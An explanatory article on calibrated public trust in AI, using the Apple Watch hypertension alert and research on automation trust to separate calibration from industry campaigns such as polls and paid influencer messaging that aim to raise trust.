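# Calibrated public trust in AI and industry efforts to increase trust

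## What calibrated trust in AI means

People have calibrated trust in an AI system when they rely on it where it is reliable and hold back where it is not. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories, where operators caused damage by trusting machines too much or too little. Researchers now apply it to AI, with particular urgency in medicine, where either mistake can hurt a patient. Many companies and advocacy groups, and some governments, instead want the public to trust and use AI more. Trust-building advocacy is communication meant to increase trust, whether or not the system has become more reliable.

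An Apple Watch feature shows how one tool can deserve trust on one task and not on another. The watch's optical sensor tracks the wearer's blood flow over 30 days, and a machine-learning model alerts the wearer if it finds patterns that suggest hypertension (high blood pressure). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the feature in September 2025. In Apple's validation study, the feature alerted 41.2% of the people with hypertension and gave no alert to 92.3% of those without it (FDA, 2025).

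Those error rates justify much more trust in an alert than in the absence of one. Take 1,000 people aged 60 or over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension. About 450 of them have it, according to a national survey estimate reported in *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (University of Utah, 2026). The watch alerts about 185 of those 450 and misses the other 265. It also alerts about 42 of the 550 people without hypertension. So 81% of the 227 people who get an alert have hypertension, as do 34% of the 773 who get no alert.

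An older wearer therefore has good reason to follow up an alert with a proper cuff measurement, and little reason to feel safe if no alert comes. Among adults under 30, 14% have undiagnosed hypertension. An alert raises that probability only to 47%, while the absence of an alert lowers it to 10%. The software and its error rates are the same in both age groups, but what wearers can safely conclude from the result depends on their age.

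### The basic terms

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or organisation when something can go wrong, though definitions vary. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Both definitions require that the person has something to lose.

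Reliance is what a person does with a system, whatever they say about it. A wearer who praises the watch but ignores its alerts does not rely on them. Reliability is how often a system gives the right result on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because reliability can change with them. For example, "81% of alerts are right" is true for people over 60 but badly wrong for people under 30.

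Trustworthiness means having the properties that make trust deserved. For software, that is mainly reliability. For an organisation, it also includes honesty and regard for the people its decisions affect. People can't observe trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which people infer from cues such as their own experience or a certification label. One person's assessment then becomes a cue for others, so an early mistake, by a certifier for instance, can spread.

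People can trust an output, the company behind it, or the bodies that oversee both. The watch involves all three. The wearer decides whether to believe an alert. Apple built the algorithm and ran the study that produced the error rates, and the university researchers started their own estimate from those rates, so a reader who accepts the 81% is also trusting Apple's measurements. The FDA cleared the feature after finding it "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, a program that looks for signs of a heart-muscle disease in electrocardiograms. That finding is narrower than many wearers will assume when they hear that a regulator cleared the feature.

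Trust in one of these does not carry over neatly to the others. Lee and See reviewed workplace research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and just they thought it was. The comparable grounds they listed for trusting automation were its performance, the process by which it works, and its designers' purpose. A motive to lie falls under purpose, and matters much more when judging a company than a blood-pressure alert.

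### Misuse, disuse and Lee and See's model

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", terms the field still uses. Misuse often involves automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong.

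Too much trust in automation has contributed to accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Paper mill operators provide an example of disuse, since they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Wong and colleagues cite examples of both problems in medicine: clinicians override medication warnings after too many useless ones, and software failures in the Therac-25, a medical device, caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily.

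Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which they attributed to designers setting a threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The younger watch-wearers face this problem because hypertension is uncommon among them. More than half of their alerts are false, even though the watch wrongly alerts only about 8% of people without hypertension.

Lee and See turned this research into a general account of when trust is appropriate. In their model, calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Resolution is how well that trust distinguishes the cases a system handles well from those it handles badly. When resolution is poor, even large differences in performance barely change a person's trust.

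They added specificity, which comes in two forms. Functional specificity means that people trust particular functions rather than the whole product. An Apple Watch wearer, for example, would believe an alert without drawing any conclusion from the absence of one. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes. This is hard with software because users may not notice a change. The FDA approved a plan that lets Apple change the hypertension feature without a new submission, provided the changes stay within the plan, and the alert could look the same before and after.

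In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, operators' trust tended to follow a system's worst behaviour more than its typical behaviour, and a poor first impression lasted after reliability improved. They suggested that distrust sustains itself because people stop using a system they distrust and so never see it improve. People who are disposed to trust don't necessarily trust blindly. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See speculated that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances.

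### The trust gap and its cause

The simplest way to express miscalibration is as a signed gap:

trust gap = trust − reliability

Trust and reliability must be on the same scale before one can be subtracted from the other. Trust can be measured as the share of answers a person expects to be right, and reliability as the share that are right. Trust minus reliability is positive when the person overtrusts the system, negative when they undertrust it, and near zero when their trust is calibrated. For example, someone who expects 95% of alerts to be right overtrusts them by 14 percentage points among the over-60s, where 81% are right, and by 48 points among the under-30s, where 47% are right.

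In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a working chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during a conversation, and warns when the gap between them passes a threshold in either direction. Designers can set a smaller threshold where the stakes are higher. Across 144 recorded steps in hiring, financial and legal scenarios, the researchers found a fault in their own design, which based its starting estimate of trustworthiness on a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand. The software can therefore calculate a precise gap using the wrong value for trustworthiness.

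Lee and See used "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) note in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* that later writers mostly prefer "undertrust". The change is useful because distrust can be correct, as when a person expects a bad system to fail.

Trust may match a system's trustworthiness only by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But the interface does not make the predictions accurate, and if the model got worse while the interface stayed the same, the user would trust it just as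 much.

They derive a test from this. Researchers measure people's trust, change the system's real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. A single survey cannot show this, whatever the score. Calibrated trust in the full sense has to match the system's reliability and change when that reliability changes. Philosophers dispute whether even this is the right ideal.

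### Why more trust on average is not the goal

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, and 80% of cases are common. A user working alone is right in 75% of both. A user who always follows the AI is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of all cases, and one who never follows it is right in 75%. A user who follows it on common cases and decides the rare ones alone is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%.

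Now suppose a user has heard that the AI is right 84% of the time and expects that accuracy on every case. The average gap between this user's trust and the AI's accuracy is zero, but the user's trust is 6 points too low on common cases and 24 points too high on rare ones. These errors cancel only because common cases are four times as numerous. Since 84% is higher than the user's own accuracy of 75%, the user follows the AI every time, including on the rare cases where working alone would have been better.

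The table compares five users who follow the AI whenever they trust it more than they trust themselves.

| Trust on common cases | Trust on rare cases | Average trust | When the user follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Never | 75% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | Always | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Always | 84% |
| 90% | 60% | 84% | Common cases only | 87% |
| 80% | 50% | 74% | Common cases only | 87% |

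The first two rows support an argument for raising trust. A campaign that moved a sceptic from 70% to 84% would add nine right answers in every hundred cases, three times what the user at 84% everywhere could gain by learning to tell the cases apart. But raising trust from 84% to 95% gains nothing. Two users with the same average of 84% get different results, and the user in the last row, who undertrusts the AI on both kinds of case, does better than one whose average is 21 points higher. These differences come from resolution. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

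The example favors the selective user by assuming that a person can tell a common case from a rare one before deciding, which is often the hard part. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, although a missed rare disease may do more harm than several needless tests. Jacovi and colleagues extend the point to a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, users can still rely on it in the cases where it tends to be right. On their view, trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall score than on knowing what distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

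### How researchers measure trust

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires and measure reliance by recording what people do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) examines a questionnaire in which people rate nine statements from 1 to 5, and the average is the trust score. The statements concern the system's competence, its benevolence towards the user, the risk of using it, and the legal and technical safeguards around it. The researchers gave the questionnaire to 938 people in surveys about police facial recognition and biometric payment, and also asked them to describe their trust in words.

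Some researchers who surveyed people's trust in AI technologies argue that the highest trust score is not the best one, and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. This is sensible as a rule of thumb, but their participants had watched a short video about each technology, and the surveys included no measure of how often such systems err. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether "I trust it moderately" is too much trust or too little.

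The numbers themselves are also hard to interpret. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, and whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Experiments also often involve no risk, and if participants lose nothing when the AI is wrong, the study has not measured trust as defined above.

Behavioural studies commonly count how often people agree with the AI, which does not separate good reliance from bad. In every hundred cases, the AI in the worked example gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The user who always follows it accepts all 100. The user who follows it only on common cases accepts 80, made up of 72 of the 84 right answers (86%) and 8 of the 16 wrong ones (50%). The first user therefore scores higher on agreement despite being less successful.

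Measuring separately how often a person rejects correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice shows whether they do much of either, and so whether they underuse or overuse the system. A person who agrees with the advice may not have relied on it, since they might have given the same answer anyway. A study can check this by asking for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards.

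Benk and colleagues point to several experiments in which people's questionnaire answers about trust did not always match their behaviour. This is partly because behaviour also depends on things other than trust. Schlicker and colleagues explain that people who trust a system may still do a task themselves because the stakes are high, while people who doubt it may go along with it because they are short of time or because everyone around them does. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

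The trust people report may also depend on how much a mistake would matter. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its false but plausible answers, and 11% of the users among them said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant trusted it "100%" where a mistake would not matter and "more like 70-80%" where the answer had to be correct. The participant did not suggest that ChatGPT was more accurate on the unimportant questions. If a questionnaire asked for a single figure, this person might give either one, depending on which task came to mind.

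## Objections to calibrated trust as a goal

The case for calibrated trust seems simple. People come to harm by relying on bad systems and lose out by ignoring good ones, so their trust should follow reliability. Spelled out, the argument has six premises, and critics have attacked all of them:

1. People's attitude to an AI system really is a kind of trust.
2. Designers and governments should care about that attitude, as well as about how good the system is.
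3. A system's reliability determines how much trust in it is right.
4. What people mainly have to decide, when they use AI, is whether to follow it.
5. People can find out how reliable a system is.
6. Nothing except reliability matters to how far they should trust it.

Two of the objections change the goal itself. The first is that some decisions have no right answer, so no one can measure how reliable a tool is at making them. The second is that people have to judge the purposes of a tool's owner as well as the tool's accuracy. The other objections affect the wording of the goal or make it harder to reach.

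### Trust or reliance

Many philosophers think trust involves more than a willingness to depend on something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of one person counting on another to bring lunch. If the other person never committed to bringing it, this is only reliance. If the two regularly eat together and have discussed the next day's meal, the person left without lunch can feel betrayed and expect an apology. People also depend on chairs and the weather, which cannot betray them.

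Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, conclude that people should rely on AI without trusting it. In their view, trusting someone means expecting that person to do the right thing for the right reasons, and software can't act for moral reasons. Their main example is a tool that scores calls alleging child mistreatment by how likely child welfare services are to become involved. A human screener decides whether to investigate, unless the score is high enough to make an investigation mandatory. The screener needs to know how often the score is right, and a program that imitated moral concern wouldn't help with that. Dorsch and Deroy would therefore give people reliability scores, which some experiments suggest improve calibration.

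Such scores are often missing, or too coarse for calibrating trust. Dorsch and Deroy's example is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of a system's alerts that are right and the share of real cases it catches. On the figures for Apple's hypertension feature, F1 is about 0.55 for people over 60 and 0.44 for people under 30. A wearer couldn't work out from either number that 81% of alerts are right in the older group and 47% in the younger. A score can also mislead if the test data are old or include few people like the patient. Benchmark results for general chatbots give only a rough idea of how well a chatbot will handle a particular request. Dorsch and Deroy restrict their argument to systems trained on data with known right answers, which excludes most uses of chatbots. Even with a good score, people still have to trust the engineers, companies or regulators who chose it.

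Other writers defend the word "trust". Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes applying it to AI but acknowledges two counterarguments: some people do experience trust in AI, and people trust animals and institutions, which aren't human either. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That shows how people think about AI, though they could be mistaken. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) want a separate notion of trust for AI. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, their notion requires reliability and qualities such as fairness and privacy protection, but not goodwill. Critics answer that software does not enter a relationship of trust just by taking over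 the job of a person others trusted.

This dispute barely changes the goal. If trust is just a willingness to depend on something, people can trust a blood-pressure alert without thinking it means well. Dorsch and Deroy also want people to depend on AI as far as its reliability warrants, but would call this calibrated reliance. Their worry about the word matters more in public communication, where "trustworthy AI" may encourage people to think software has a character. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, recommends emphasising reliability when describing a tool. It says the proper objects of trust are the developers, implementers and clinicians behind the tool.

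### Building trustworthy systems and leaving trust alone

Zanotti (2025), in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, accepts that AI can be trustworthy but argues that developers should not aim to make people trust it. Zanotti's reasons are that trust depends on many factors unrelated to a system's merit, that some common ways of fostering it are ethically questionable, and that people who trust a system may stop monitoring it while many of its risks are still unknown.

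Psychologists have plenty of evidence for the first point. People trust AI agents less when the agents seem cold, according to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gained from it. Studies disagree on whether explaining how a system works raises trust, though explanations ought to help people judge the system. Kara, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, complains that designers now ask how to make people want to trust a system instead of whether people should trust it.

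Well-calibrated trust can still lead people to stop monitoring a system. *Caveat usor* (2023) describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person no longer asks whether the thing is doing its job. Someone could have excellent reasons to adopt this attitude towards a system that is right 95% of the time, but would then miss its errors and any sign that it had got worse. *Caveat usor* concludes that people should never trust an AI system blindly, however well its makers designed it.

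Still, people can use a good system badly. Duenser and Douglas (2023) point out in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that users can distrust a trustworthy AI or trust an untrustworthy one, so developers also have to consider how trust forms. In the earlier example of common and rare cases, the same AI helped a user who followed it selectively more than one who always followed it.

Zanotti's argument is stronger against campaigns to raise trust than against calibration. Everett and colleagues agree that being trustworthy matters more than being trusted, and they recommend calibrated trust in the same passage. The objection does raise a practical difficulty, which is that people tend to stop checking something once they trust it, so somebody else has to notice when its reliability changes.

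### Who decides how much trust is right

Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, reviewed 82 publications on healthcare professionals' trust in AI, eleven of which discussed overtrust and undertrust. The reviewers object that these terms imply a universal standard for how much people should trust AI, while the literature does not address who defines it. They also doubt that a system's trustworthiness is stable and independent of who assesses it. Even when a tool meets every technical criterion, staff may hesitate to use it because its advice conflicts with their clinical intuition or because they are thinking about legal liability.

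Two people can have the same accurate expectations of a system and reasonably rely on it to different degrees, because their values differ. Among people under 30 who get no alert from the watch, about 10% have hypertension, and that figure does not depend on anyone's values. If a young wearer thinks missing hypertension would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary cuff measurement, it makes sense to get measured whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, and so to get measured even without an alert. A second young wearer, who thinks it only five times as bad, should get measured only when the probability is above 1 in 6, or about 17%, and can reasonably do nothing. Both have perfectly calibrated trust, because both correctly put their chance of hypertension at about 10%.

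Choosing what to measure still involves a value judgment. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 45% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A hospital might calibrate its staff's trust to that figure, but a patient from the smaller group would have good reason to call the result overtrust. The figure is correct across all patients, but this patient needs to know how accurate the tool is for their own group.

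Piehl and colleagues are right that "overtrust" on its own is an incomplete description. A researcher who uses the word should say which task, which people and which measure of success. This is compatible with calibration, since reliability always refers to a stated task and conditions, but it means that others can contest the choice of measure. The review left out studies of patients and the public, who have the most at stake in that choice.

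### Decisions with no right answer to check

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration puts too much emphasis on whether to follow the AI. Their paper, about alignment in which people and AI systems adjust to each other, opens with a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Although the recommendation was correct, nothing in the exchange raised the possibility of waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced.

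Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the goals and can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they can't. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare with the AI's and a fixed standard for judging it, and many large-world decisions have neither. People often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI's advice can change what they want and therefore the standard by which they would judge the advice.

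They describe three levels at which AI could help: recommending an option, helping choose a strategy for deciding, and helping work out the goals and alternatives. Deferring to an AI is only one strategy. Others include following a rule or proceeding in small steps. A tool that offers one recommendation for the user to accept or reject has already fixed the strategy, goals and alternatives.

The paper's conclusion is weaker than its title, since Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined decisions and object to it only as a general-purpose standard. The hiker also made an ordinary calibration mistake, because a tool that reliably finds the shortest path may be useless for finding the safest. But better calibration would not have settled whether a shorter walk was worth giving up some shelter.

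Medicine involves both kinds of decision. A cuff measurement can show whether a hypertension alert was right. But whether an 80-year-old should start a drug with unpleasant side effects depends partly on what that person wants from the coming years, so no test set contains the answer. The goal has to change for such decisions, because people can calibrate their trust in the AI's estimate of the side effects, but how often the AI is right is the wrong test for its advice on whether to accept them. An alternative is to judge how the decision was made, though Benk and Sokol admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury.

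### Evidence that people can judge

Hardly any patients can test a diagnostic system, though some can learn from experience. In *Can We Build Trustworthy AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) expect people to build trust by trying systems in different contexts and observing how they behave. This works when mistakes are visible. A driver soon notices bad directions, but someone whose watch fails to detect their hypertension doesn't notice the error. If calibration depends on users checking systems themselves, it can also become a way of blaming them. Piehl and colleagues similarly object that accounts treating trust as the user's choice place responsibility on users instead of on developers and institutions.

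In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill addressed the same problem in other professions and institutions, arguing that society should aim for well-placed trust, which people give to the trustworthy and refuse to the untrustworthy, rather than simply more trust. People often trust deceivers and refuse to trust those who are honest. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, quotes O'Neill's reason for keeping trust and trustworthiness apart: "Being trustworthy helps in gaining trust, but is neither necessary nor sufficient."

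O'Neill was also sceptical of transparency as a remedy. An institution can publish huge amounts of material that outsiders can't assess, and publication doesn't stop it from deceiving them. In the lectures and later essays, O'Neill argued that people need evidence they can understand and judge about whether a person or body is honest, competent and reliable in a particular matter. A blanket question such as "do you trust doctors?" is not much use, because people sensibly trust someone with one task and not with another.

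For the watch, that rules out both a slogan about trustworthy AI and a 200-page technical file. A young wearer could use a statement that 47 of every 100 people their age who get an alert have hypertension, along with the name of whoever measured this, but would still have to decide whether to believe that source. O'Neill's answer therefore largely replaces judging software with judging [the bodies that test it](#), which is easier only if those bodies give people reasons to believe them. The objection shows that calibrated trust is harder to achieve, but it doesn't make it a worse goal.

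### Accurate tools and their owners' purposes

A person may accept that a system is accurate and still have good reason to avoid it. Social media feed algorithms can be very reliable at keeping people scrolling, as their owners intended. That reliability gives users no reason to trust them, and may be a reason for caution. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) criticises the common technical view that people should trust a system once an evaluation shows that it reliably fulfils its purpose. It defends distrust where someone is using the system against a person's interests.

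Everett and colleagues make a related distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. With better sensors, autonomous weapons could outperform soldiers, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Which kind of trust matters more depends on the product. In one study of 20 AI systems, performance was the better indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while morality was for autonomous killer drones.

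A defender of calibration could answer that these systems are unreliable at what the user wants. On this view, a feed that keeps someone awake until 2 a.m. has failed to inform or entertain them. That answer covers some cases, but an owner's purposes also affect things outside the task. Suppose a company planned to sell its customers' blood-pressure results to insurers. The watch's alerts would be as accurate as before. Someone who expected 81% of them to be right, but refused to wear the watch because of the insurers, would have a trust gap of zero. It would be wrong to call that refusal undertrust, and more accuracy figures would not address the reason for it.

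The distinction also limits distrust. Someone who says the alerts must be wrong because the company is greedy is making a claim about accuracy, which an independent test could refute. But the company's motives are relevant to judging accuracy when the company is the only source of the figures.

This objection changes the goal by requiring trust to match more than one thing. Trust in an output should match its reliability, while trust in the organisation behind it should match that organisation's honesty and its regard for the people affected. Reliable outputs are only weak evidence of either quality in the organisation. Even if people calibrated both kinds of trust well, they would still have to decide whether to use the system. Everett and colleagues imagine an AI that people could trust to teach and grade assignments as well as human teachers do, and point out that a school might still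 not want it to replace its teachers.

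## Efforts to increase trust and how they differ from calibration

Efforts to increase trust differ most clearly from calibration when a product deserves less trust than people place in it. Calibration then requires saying so, which companies seldom have a commercial reason to do. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report*, written for the polling firm Morning Consult, describes consumer distrust as a growing threat to the AI industry. Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew (2026) that AI companies need trust in order to collect users' data and make money from it. Governments can also have political reasons to promote trust in AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the US administration was casting effective altruists, who focus on reducing harm from AI, as the enemy.

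### Four activities and a test

"Building trust" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a company sells an app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. The company could:

- improve the app so that it misses fewer cancers
- ask a hospital to test the app, and promise in advance to publish the result
- advertise the stories of three patients whose cancers the app found
- pay a popular doctor on TikTok to praise it.

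A useful test is whether the message would have been different if the product were less reliable. The hospital's figures would have been worse, but the patients' stories would probably have been the same. Among 1,000 users with skin cancer, an app that detects 95% of cancers produces 950 success stories and an app that detects half produces 500, so either company can easily find three. The paid doctor would also say much the same, unless they tried the app first and cared more about their reputation than the fee. Improving the app makes it deserve more trust but sends no message, so the public may not notice until someone publishes evidence.

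Apple's validation study of its hypertension feature passes the test because it showed that the watch gives no alert to most people who have hypertension, a result that an advertiser would be unlikely to publicize.

A message can fail the test and still be true, since the three patients may be real and grateful. A message that fails gives people little reason to change their minds about how reliable the app is. Outsiders can't see what the company would have published about a worse product, but they can ask who chose the examples, whether the company committed to publishing before it knew the result, and what happened to the failures.

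### The Morning Consult poll

In September 2026, Morning Consult showed 1,522 US adults 65 real examples of AI use in areas such as medicine, fraud prevention and disaster response. All 65 were positive. The share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%, according to the Axios article *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026).

Scribner also lists the five most persuasive examples, each with a "trust bump" of 54% to 56%. This is the share of respondents who said the example made them trust AI "a lot" or "somewhat" more, not the number of points by which trust rose. All 65 examples together raised trust by 14 points. The top five differ by less than the poll's three-point margin of error, so their order means little.

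The examples fail the test because a pollster could have found 65 successes even if most AI products were bad. Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that more than 200,000 phone apps now promote AI features. If only one in a thousand worked well, the pollster would still have 200 to choose from.

Most of the top five also lack the numbers needed to judge the tool. One system flagged more than 130,000 at-risk veterans, but the summary omits how many it missed. A Mayo Clinic tool spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis, but because the disease is rare, most of the tool's alarms could still be false. The most informative example is a Johns Hopkins system that cut deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by about 20%. That figure measures patient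 outcomes, though only for one system.

Morning Consult measured which examples raise trust, but the result can't show whether trust of 55% is better than 41%. Both numbers are shares of people who trust AI, so subtracting a system's accuracy from them wouldn't give a trust gap. People who have just read 65 favourable examples may also guess which answer the pollster expects. A poll about calibration could adapt the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, by showing some respondents accounts of reliable tools and others accounts of unreliable ones.

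### Messages about AI as a whole

The Johns Hopkins result is weak evidence about another company's sepsis alarm at another hospital. The second alarm may use a different model, trained on different patients, and the staff may respond to it differently. But a respondent who reads about the first alarm and then rates their trust in "AI" gives one answer that covers both alarms, as well as chatbots and self-driving cars. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) distinguish trust in AI as a technology from trust in a particular model, and warn that users can't always make such distinctions.

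Suppose one AI tool is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and the public expects both to be right 75% of the time. A campaign about the benefits of AI then raises that expectation to 85%. People now undertrust the good tool by 10 points instead of 20, but overtrust the bad one by 25 points instead of 15. The average error is 17.5 points before and after the campaign, and people are no better at telling which tool to use. If most tools were like the good one, the campaign would reduce the average error, but it still wouldn't help anyone recognise the bad ones.

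Industry groups nonetheless run campaigns of this kind. TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* announces an effort by a network of technology executives to teach the public how AI improves lives, helps the economy and keeps people safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a "glitzy marketing campaign" will not win back the public's trust and that actual results will (quoted in Willison, 2026). Results are better evidence than slogans, but if AI helped to cure a cancer, that would not show whether a particular chatbot gives the right dose of a drug.

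### How people use cues, and how sellers can fake them

Few people look up an error rate before deciding to trust something. Liao, of Microsoft Research, and Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, write that people rely on "trustworthiness cues", meaning any information in a system that contributes to a judgement of trust. People who have the time, knowledge and motivation may examine these cues carefully. Others use mental shortcuts, such as trusting what an authority has certified or what many other people like. Some assume that a system must be capable because it explains its answers, without checking whether the explanations make sense. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar cite, people judging websites mentioned design more often than any other cue.

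These shortcuts often work, and people need them, but a seller can supply a cue without the quality it is supposed to indicate. Liao and Sundar therefore call a cue "warranted" only if its maker uses it truthfully, it reflects something real about the system's trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust.

An attractive design fails the second condition, and even an accurate statistic can fail the third. A wearer might read the 92.3% from Apple's study as the chance that someone who gets no alert is free of hypertension, but for people over 60 that chance is about 66%.

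To make deception harder, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, including audits, thorough documentation and certification by established review boards. They borrow the idea from evolutionary research, in which a signal is reliable if weaker individuals can't send it. But they define expense more loosely, as any investment needed to make a cue believable. A Super Bowl advertisement might meet that definition, although a rich company with a bad product can afford one. An honest audit is better evidence because a bad system is less likely to pass, however much its owner spends. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could put small companies at a disadvantage, and that the link between expense and truthfulness needs more work.

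### Build American AI

Organisations can buy cues such as endorsements and popularity, and Build American AI, a US nonprofit, has paid for both. Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists* reports that the nonprofit is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the co-founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI does not have to disclose its own donors.

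In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on the group's campaign to recruit social media influencers. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, reproduces parts of the report. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Build American AI supplied sample wording that ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

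Lorenz describes posts by two influencers whose audiences are interested in family life. One, Megan Linke, explained how AI helps with staying organised and said it was important to keep building AI in the United States. Both influencers labelled their posts as advertisements without naming the sponsor. The Tech Oversight Project calls the ads "undisclosed", although viewers could tell that someone had paid, just not who.

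The sponsor's name matters because it is also a cue. Liao and Sundar cite research in which people judging websites considered signs that someone was trying to persuade them. Viewers who don't know that an industry-backed group paid for a video can't fully account for the attempt to persuade them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) describes the same problem in election campaigns.

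Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 supporters in Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that collected sign-ups, or roughly a dollar per supporter. The ads invited people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. The supporters may be sincere, but their number depends heavily on the advertising budget. People can also agree with that slogan without having any view about how well AI works.

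There is weaker evidence of a larger paid network. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by an industry watchdog, traced links posted by more than 80 influencers to a marketing company called Urban Legend, and concluded that the company had probably paid them. Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one that did named Build American AI. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so paid messages can also be used to lower trust in particular companies. An archived 2023 version of Urban Legend's terms based creators' fees on measured responses such as clicks, so a creator would earn as much for a false claim as for a true one that attracted the same number of clicks.

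Companies also pay influencers to promote their own products. Google and Microsoft have each offered some creators at least $400,000 for campaigns lasting several months, according to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). The creators usually demonstrate AI tools on real tasks. This is somewhat more informative than praise, because a tool that never worked would be hard to demonstrate. But a creator can keep recording until the tool works, and viewers won't know how many attempts that took.

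### Arguments about policy

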